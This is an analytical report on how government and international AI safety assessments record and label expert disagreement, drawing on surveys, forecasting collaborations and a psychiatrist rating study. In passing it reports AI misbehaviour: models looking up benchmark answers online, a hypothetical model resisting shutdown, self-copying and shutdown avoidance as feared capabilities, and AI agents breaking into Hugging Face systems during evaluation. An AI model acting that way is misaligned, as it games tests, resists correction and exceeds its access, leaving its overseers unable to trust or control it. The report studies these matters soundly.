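# Reporting expert disagreement in government AI safety assessments, and labelling contested claims as disputed

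## What counts as a disputed claim in a government AI safety assessment?

A government AI safety assessment is a document in which a public body, or experts it has commissioned, states what AI systems can do or what risks they pose. The best-known ones have all appeared since November 2023, when the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers and officials rely on them because few could run the tests or work through the research themselves. The people who could do so often disagree about the documents' claims, and readers usually have to take the writers' word for how much disagreement there was.

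### The documents and the people who write them

In a test report, the evaluator (the body that runs the tests or writes the assessment) presents its own measurements of particular AI models. In a synthesis report, a group of experts summarises existing research, most of it by other people. An auditor checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against an existing standard, such as a law or the company's own safety policy, and gives an opinion on whether it complies. National audit offices and private firms have long audited financial accounts, but auditing AI is a new practice.

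The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for risks to national security and public safety. In December 2025 it published a Frontier AI Trends Report that draws on two years of testing (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses it. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its present name and lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessing both American and "adversary" systems. The new name fits the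 federal government's wider use of "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Older test reports call the same body CAISI. CAISSI and AISI both belong to a ten-member network of government institutes, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

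The two main synthesis reports are international. The governments at the Bletchley summit started the International AI Safety Report, and staff at AISI and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, guided the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members must publish a report every year, which the UN does not review or approve, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The first, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), came out in July 2026.

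Bengio co-chairs the UN panel too, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. So when the two reports agree, that doesn't amount to two fully independent opinions.

### Disputed, uncertain and false

A finding is a single claim in a report that could be true or false independently of the others. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. A main conclusion is the overall judgement that the writers draw from their findings. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* contains an example, the panel's "central warning" that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth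 of AI's capabilities. No single experiment could show this, and the conclusion rests on dozens of findings, some of which matter to it far more than others.

A claim is disputed when at least one person qualified to judge it rejects it and gives reasons. It is uncertain when the evidence does not settle it, whether or not experts disagree. People use the two words almost interchangeably.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot raises the share of beginners who complete a certain laboratory procedure from 20% to 35%. The finding is invented, and so are the four situations in which a reader might meet it:

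| | Every qualified expert accepts the finding | At least one qualified expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Three separate teams ran large trials and got similar results. | The same three trials exist, but a virologist objects that the scorers passed samples a working laboratory would throw out. |
| Weak evidence | One team ran one trial with 24 people. Experts treat the result as the best guess available and expect it to move. | The same small trial exists, and a statistician objects that the chatbot group happened to contain more biology students. |

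A finding that rests on a small trial nobody objects to is uncertain but undisputed. If it rests instead on three large trials and a virologist objects to them, it is disputed, even though the evidence for it is about as good as evidence in this field gets. Calling the finding "uncertain" in both cases leaves out what readers most need to know, because the remedies differ. More participants would help with the small trial but would not address the virologist's objection, which requires someone to re-examine the samples.

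Government AI safety assessments often contain uncertainty that involves no disagreement among experts. For example, NIST has published a statistical method for estimating how precise test scores are, and tried it on results from 22 leading language models on three standard tests. A score with a wide margin of error would be uncertain even if every statistician accepted the calculation.

Calling a finding disputed or undisputed doesn't settle whether it is true. If a bug in the scoring software inflated the 35% and nobody has noticed, the finding is false even though no one disputes it. The finding may well be true, though disputed, if the virologist has misread the scoring rules.

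One objector is a low bar, but a higher one would be arbitrary and would build a head count into the definition, when readers want to know how good the grounds are. As a result, "disputed" doesn't mean much by itself, because it covers both a lone objector with a weak point and half a profession with a strong one. The two conditions do exclude some objections. Someone who rejects a finding and won't say why has not disputed it in this sense. The objector's qualification also has to match the claim. The statistician can challenge the comparison between the groups without knowing any virology, while an eminent computer scientist may have no particular standing on whether a sample is usable.

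Dissent is narrower than dispute. It is a recorded statement by a participant in an assessment who rejects part of it. An outside critic's objection to a finding is therefore a dispute, not a dissent. A panel member who complains in a meeting and then signs the text has not dissented either.

### Five things an expert can reject

Most assessments get from a number to a judgement in several steps, and experts can accept the early steps and refuse a later one.

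The measurement is the score itself, and evaluators have no settled rules for producing it. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide open for comment until March 2026. One problem the draft covers is cheating, such as when a model searches for the answers online, the news site ExecutiveGov reported. An expert who challenges a score because the model looked up a fifth of its answers is disputing the measurement. So is an expert who argues that a score is too low because of poor elicitation. Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance.

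Interpretation means deciding what a score shows. The same draft asks evaluators to document whether a test measures the ability they care about directly or through a proxy. An expert could accept every score behind AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by "four to seven months" and still dispute that this describes the overall gap. The expert might argue that open-weight models match older closed models on the tested tasks but lag further behind on everything else.

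Experts can also dispute the extrapolation from test results to real use. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. They mention a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own with software tools, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. An expert might accept that the agent found them and that this shows real skill at finding flaws, but reject the further claim that a criminal with the same agent could break into a company whose security staff are watching.

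Disputed claims can also be forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Some expect new work to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Both groups can accept the same current employment data and still disagree. Events will eventually show who was right, but probably after governments have had to choose a policy.

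No test could settle whether a risk is acceptable. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Two experts might agree on the test results, the quality of the safeguards and the odds of misuse, yet disagree about whether the companies should have released the models. Some evaluators try to avoid making this judgement. In AISI's early days, the British technology trade association techUK (2024) wrote that the institute did not intend its tests to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and that it left release decisions to the developers. Avoiding the judgement is harder for an evaluator whose tests feed into those decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the US administration's framework for testing frontier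 systems before deployment.

An error in an early step weakens the later steps that depend on it. If the score is wrong, the conclusions the writers drew from it lose support, whereas a dispute over acceptable risk doesn't affect the score. Readers need to know which step the expert disputes, so "Experts dispute this section" is almost always too vague.

### Who objects, and from where

An objection from a panel member carries some weight because the member saw the drafts and heard the arguments for the text. Members also have reasons to keep quiet, since a public split can weaken a document they spent months on. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. This helps readers understand where an objection comes from, provided someone records it.

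For the International AI Safety Report, the writers consider reviewers' comments on the draft and incorporate them "where appropriate", and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the result. This is normal for a large report, but it means that a reviewer can reject a finding on good grounds and be overruled, with no record of the disagreement in the published text.

Objections from the company whose model the evaluator tested are hard to weigh. The company knows the model better than anyone, including how to get good performance out of it, but it also has a financial interest in the result. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all listed among the industry reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers risks from the kind of systems they sell. A commercial interest is a reason to check a company's objection against the data, but not to ignore it.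 An evaluator that gets access to models through voluntary agreements may also have an interest, because it could lose that access by annoying the companies.

Outside experts are freer to speak but usually know less about how the writers reached their conclusions. They can comment formally on some documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft CAISSI guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from an AI system, and CAISSI is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027. Comments on a testing guide can change how evaluators work in future, but they don't attach an objection to a published report. Critics who object to a published report mostly turn to the press. In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report*, for example, a critic argues that the panel smoothed over disagreements that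 its mandate required it to document.

Another government may have technical staff as good as the evaluator's, but also a national interest in the result. If the Chinese government objected to CAISSI's assessment of a Chinese company's model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both the motive and the data behind the objection would deserve careful examination. The assessment deserves the same scrutiny, because NIST also charges CAISSI with representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and in October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. None of this makes the measurements wrong. A government's position also affects how it can object. China was among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the United States was not, so the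 US government had no nominee on the advisory panel to object on its behalf.

### What the reader of a summary needs

Many decision-makers will read only a summary, and some have little choice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers its executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French. Others get a letter, such as the one the AI Security Institute addressed to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026.

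A minister reading an assessment needs to know whether a dispute affects its main conclusion. The summary of the UN report includes the finding that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. If an expert disputed that figure and the true number turned out to be half as large, the panel's warning about safeguards would still stand. The summary also includes the finding that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. If a qualified expert rejected that finding with good reasons, the warning would lose some of its support, and a minister ought to hear about the dispute before acting on the warning. A minister who saw only the word "disputed" beside each finding could not tell which dispute was a reason to hesitate.

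## Why do qualified experts read the same AI evidence differently?

Experts who dispute a finding may have tested the system differently, know different things, expect different futures or want different things from AI. More testing can usually resolve a dispute about a test score. It helps much less with a forecast about the year 2100, and it can't determine what counts as a good answer to a suicidal user. Depending on the dispute, a minister may need to order more tests, wait to see what happens or make a choice.

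### Two scores for one system

A model's score depends partly on what the evaluator lets it do. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt per run will report a success rate of about 20%. Another allows ten attempts per run and counts the run as a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the second evaluator will report about 89%. Both measurements are correct. The prompt, tools and time limit can also change the score.

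Tests of how well AI predicts world events show how much such choices matter. The forecasting website Metaculus gives AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. An evaluator who pooled every bot would conclude that the professionals were well ahead, while one who pooled only the best ten would find no clear difference.

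Readers of Metaculus's data could also have reached either view that spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a graph on which AI seemed, as of May, to be approaching the site's ordinary crowd but was still far from the professionals. Yet in the spring tournament, a team of bots came within 1.25 points of the professionals. Elicitation probably explains part of the difference. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems with a "harness", software that surrounds a model with prompts and tools, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An evaluator who tests only the general model could miss what a more determined user can already do with AI.

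These comparisons involve many systems and test forecasting, which isn't a dangerous capability, but an evaluator testing a single model for hacking skill faces the same choices. Disputes over these choices are the easiest to settle, because the two sides can swap prompts and tools and rerun each other's tests. A high score is easier to defend than a low one. Once someone has ruled out cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the task, whereas a low score may only show that the evaluator didn't try hard enough, and a critic can refute it by getting a higher one.

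### What the experts have read

Experts who accept the same scores may still bring different knowledge to them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

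The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". If a model resisted shutdown in a test, someone with the first view might see a software fault, while someone with the second might see an early sign of a drive for self-preservation.

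Many respondents to Field's survey didn't know the research on AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Similarly, 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, or knew only the name. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

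Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but the data fit equally well with the idea that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

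The respondents agreed on more than the two clusters suggest. While 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. A smaller majority, 57%, agreed that some current or future AIs may have welfare that we should care about. 43% said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. An official who heard only that experts are divided over catastrophic risk would miss this. The percentages are rough because people with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and AI has advanced a great deal since Field published them in early 2025.

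### Forecasts that no test can check yet

Experts sometimes give different probabilities because they are answering different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 1/6, because you know of only one star. If asked how possible it is that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. Two experts with the same evidence could therefore report 17% and 67% without disagreeing. CSET argues that AI risk resembles this die because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance.

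In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Both groups discussed the same questions over eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

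At the start of the discussions, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their forecasts didn't credit the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

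Other attempts had similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, left both sides' views largely unchanged. A later journal article on two adversarial collaborations about AI reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates, according to the abstract on *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, the Wharton faculty page of one of the organisers.

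Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Scholars can often settle part of a dispute with a joint experiment, but they can't use one to test predictions about the year 2100.

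The participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

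By the participants' own estimates, then, better tests of dangerous capabilities would narrow this dispute but not come close to ending it. Specialists still want the tests. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 of them to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security, and six of the ten areas rated most promising concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Often, however, only three or four people rated an area.

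Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the earlier tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups did poorly on four measures of AI progress, with superforecasters giving an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. A minister therefore can't yet use this record to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

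Experts and superforecasters now agree closely on a different question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast among experts who had also answered nine months earlier rose from 7.86 to 8.06. For superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The most likely reason is that both groups watched AI improve. The panel's answers don't show that the gap over catastrophe has closed, because people can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

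### Different standards for the same answer

According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, public disagreements about AI risk are mostly about cause and effect, what will happen, and what intelligence and control are, and less about moral values. Values and professional standards matter more when experts judge how an AI system ought to behave.

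In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then each independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

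To measure agreement among the three psychiatrists, Jafari and colleagues mainly used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It would be 1 if the answers differed and the psychiatrists always agreed on each answer's score, and 0 if the scores depended entirely on the scorer and on chance. For all the ratings together it was 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from disagreement and error. On individual qualities it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

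Raters can give similar scores and still produce a low value. If all the answers are about equally good, small differences between raters outweigh the real differences between answers. In this study, the psychiatrists' scores were on average about half a point from their shared mean. That is a noticeable gap on a five-point scale, but it sounds much less alarming than 0.27. The psychiatrists differed most over hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least over ADHD, though their disagreement over suicidal thoughts was only 0.14 points greater than over ADHD.

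An agreement statistic also can't show why raters differ, so Jafari and colleagues looked at the pattern of scores and interviewed the psychiatrists. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, a more one-sided pattern than carelessness would produce. They were furthest apart on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of what an AI can do. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interviews, C reported giving high scores only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

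Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B, whose scores fell between those of the other two, asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C put the user's culture and circumstances first. B also said that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues argue that more training or discussion would produce agreement only if someone gave up a defensible position, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's judgement.

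This is convincing for boundaries but less so for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different score the second time. The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, with 5 as the best score in one passage and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the answers unusually dangerous or unusually safe. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the whole profession.

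The choice of experts is part of an evaluation's design because it can change the result. For the same answers from the same models, an evaluator who hired only A would have reported an average of 3.8 for boundaries, while one who hired only C would have reported 2.1. Rating more answers would make both averages more precise but wouldn't close the gap. It would help more to ask separately what an answer contains and what it should contain. Anyone can check whether an answer reminds users that they are talking to an AI, and A and C would presumably agree on the count. They would still disagree about whether every answer should include the reminder, and whoever sets the standard has to decide that.

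## How do the international expert reports on AI record disagreement?

Unlike the three psychiatrists, experts who write a report together have to publish a joint verdict. When they disagree about a claim, they can drop it, soften it until no one objects, print both views or overrule the objector. Readers of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's Preliminary Report can rarely tell which of these happened.

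### An objection to the International AI Safety Report

Suppose a virologist thinks a draft of the 2026 report exaggerates how much AI helps novices make biological weapons. More than 30 people write the text, led by Yoshua Bengio (the chair), two lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, so the virologist may be able to object then. The writers next send a consolidated draft to 24 senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations.

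The writers can act on the virologist's comment or leave the text unchanged. Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content, so even a powerful government's nominee can't block a sentence. Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the report, presumably settles any argument the writers can't.

This arrangement keeps governments from editing the science, but the description of it mentions no way for an overruled reviewer to record dissent. The table of contents lists no annex for dissenting statements, or for reviewers' comments and the writers' replies. The report thanks its reviewers by name, which could suggest that they agreed with it.

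According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. Readers know that Bengio is responsible for every sentence, but not whether he or anyone else believes a particular one. In the introduction, the writers add that contributors "differ on some points", but do not list them.

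The report is also unclear about governments that did not take part. The United States is missing from its list of 29 nominating countries, and the report does not comment on the absence. The word "including" comes before the list, so readers can't be sure that the list is complete or tell whether the US government refused to take part.

### The UN panel's sign-off

The UN panel has an explicit duty to record disagreement. According to the report that the United Nations published in July 2026, the panel's mandate is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". The same report opens with a disclaimer that it represents a broad consensus and that nobody expects any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". ("Unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous".)

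The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and they first met in March. They divided into seven working groups on subjects such as AI science, the economy and human rights. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After meeting for three days in Madrid in April, the panel set up a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, has said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

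In June, a delegate of the European Union asked the co-chairs how they resolved scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio answered that the members had discussed in Madrid what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and give it a "go" or a "no-go". Members who disagreed couldn't veto the majority's view but could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report, which none of them chose to do.

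This is a real procedure for dissent, and the International AI Safety Report describes nothing like it. Even so, the lack of dissents is only weak evidence that the members agreed, because, as Bengio described it, they signed off on the report as a whole. A member with one serious objection could give the whole text a "no-go" or sign it, knowing that the disclaimer allowed for disagreement on individual points. Most people would sign, especially with a fixed launch date and colleagues who, in Ressa's words, had started as strangers and were "coming out as friends".

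The report's account of how the panel worked leaves out the sign-off, so people who read only the report can't learn that members could have dissented and none did, even though this is more informative than the disclaimer.

It is also unclear how much agreement a claim needed. Bengio told the General Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to what "a sufficient majority" agreed on. At the launch (transcribed in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*), Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions can't both be right for every claim. The 40 members had little need for the disclaimer if they all accepted everything, but if a majority was enough, some of the contents go beyond what everyone accepted.

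The difference matters because Ressa also told journalists that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which suggests that the members left out only claims that some of them found too alarming. But Ressa described the process as building "toward the center", so members who thought a warning was too strong may also have compromised and let it through.

### Which disagreements reach the page

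By a fairly strict count, the Preliminary Report describes open disagreement among experts on two subjects in its 39 pages of text (from the executive summary to the next steps). The subjects are how much AI will add to economic growth and whether AI interfered in certain elections. The panel doesn't attribute either disagreement to its own members. The table compares these passages with the one on jobs in the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report.

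| Subject | Who disagrees? | How many on each side? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Bengio and colleagues) | "Some" economists and "others" | Not given | Partly given: they differ on whether new jobs will offset the losses |
| Economic growth (United Nations) | Readers can trace the forecasts through the references | Not given | Different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks |
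| Elections (United Nations) | "Some experts" and "others", without references | Not given | Not given |

The summary on jobs reports that economists disagree, but not whether they are evenly split or mostly on one side. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, was a senior adviser to the report, and David Autor, who works on the same subject, reviewed it informally. The summary doesn't give either economist's position.

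The passage on growth is the best of the three. The UN panel reports that conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. In the main text, the median forecast is that AI will add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030. A footnote instead gives 1.2% as overall productivity growth and doesn't mention AI's share. If the footnote is right, the survey and the conservative estimates are less comparable than they appear, and some of the apparent disagreement isn't real.

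In the same footnote, the panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets will absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The survey included forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. If the experts disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve, their forecasts should have converged once they all assumed the same speed, but they mostly did not.

Yet at the launch Bengio told a reporter nearly the opposite, that when economists reach different conclusions, it is typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". He may have had other economists in mind. The explanation matters to a government that wants to settle the argument, because better tests of AI would help if economists differ over the speed of progress, but the government needs data on hiring and wages if they differ over how employers respond.

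The passage on elections gives readers much less information. The panel describes cases such as robocalls that used AI-generated voice clones to urge people not to vote. It notes that some experts associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It then suggests that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". This is roughly the first group's view, and the panel doesn't give the second group's reasons for disagreeing.

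The section on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, but only the entry on the wider economy mentions that forecasts diverge. The other six describe missing or poor evidence, for example on whether governance instruments work or how far AI could help someone deliberately start a pandemic. These entries usefully record uncertainty, but a reader can't tell from them whether experts are waiting for data on pandemics or have already drawn opposite conclusions from the data they have.

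The International AI Safety Report also uses wording that could mean either that nobody has good evidence or that reviewers with good evidence disagreed. For example, its executive summary describes as "uncertain" whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders.

Other disagreements came up in the co-chairs' remarks but not in the UN report. Bengio told journalists that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. Bengio saw no evidence of a plateau. The UN report's list of "possible" trajectories contains only one path, from today's early agents to self-improving ones and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". It mentions shortages of energy and data, but not the view that AI has reached a plateau. The International AI Safety Report handles the question better, with four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation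 to acceleration. Scenarios alone don't show how many experts expect each outcome, but these do show readers that slow progress is possible.

Ressa also told the General Assembly that the panel's debate had run "from risks to opportunities", with members from developing countries pressing for attention to the opportunities. In the report, this debate has become a commitment to balance, defined as avoiding undue optimism or pessimism. The members may well have found a balance they could all accept, but readers would still benefit from knowing their initial positions, because a government that cares mostly about development might weigh the evidence as the members from developing countries did.

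The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, issued in September 2026, concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

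The release treats disagreement less carefully. According to the release, the immediate lesson of the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. An expert could easily accept the first lesson and reject the second, but the release presents both as the panel's view.

### One disclaimer for every claim

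The most obvious advantage of a blanket disclaimer, a single statement that contributors need not agree with everything, is speed. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, compares the AI panel with the UN's climate panel. The climate panel's assessments take six to seven years, and governments must approve its summaries. A report on AI that took six years would be useless, and 40 people can't negotiate every sentence in six weeks.

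A disclaimer also prevents individual members from having a veto. If members could sign only a text they fully accepted, the most stubborn could weaken any finding by threatening not to sign. It is honest too, because members can't vouch for claims outside their fields. The panel includes a philosopher who can't vouch for a productivity forecast and economists who can't vouch for a claim about how language models work.

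Independence is another reason. Bengio told journalists that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and cited the political disputes over the climate panel's summary. The AI panel therefore leaves policy to a separate forum of governments. Members who had to explain each disagreement in public might also face pressure from their governments or employers, though the panel could avoid most of this pressure by publishing numbers without names.

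The main drawback of a blanket disclaimer is that it applies equally to every claim, so readers can't tell which ones to doubt. Because the UN panel wrote "broad" without giving a number, its wording would fit a case in which one member questioned a statistic about deepfakes or one in which eight of the 40 rejected the central warning about safeguards.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel smoothed over disagreements. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as stating that no member endorses every point, when it says only that members aren't expected to, but their argument doesn't depend on the misquotation. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. Where members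 disagree, they want the report to present the competing views and the basis for each, with consistent language for confidence. The climate panel already does something similar with its scale of evidence and agreement.

Some of these proposals would slow down the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its members might speak less freely if they expected to read a summary of the meeting. But the need for speed doesn't justify leaving out numbers altogether. The panel could list its ten most important findings and ask each member to mark "agree", "disagree" or "not my field". This would take a few minutes per member and would show whether anyone rejected the central warning. The panel has time to try this before its next annual report, which it plans to have ready for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

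Oweke notes that such changes are easier because the resolution that created the panel contains no rules of procedure. Governments couldn't agree on them, so the panel's leaders must write them.

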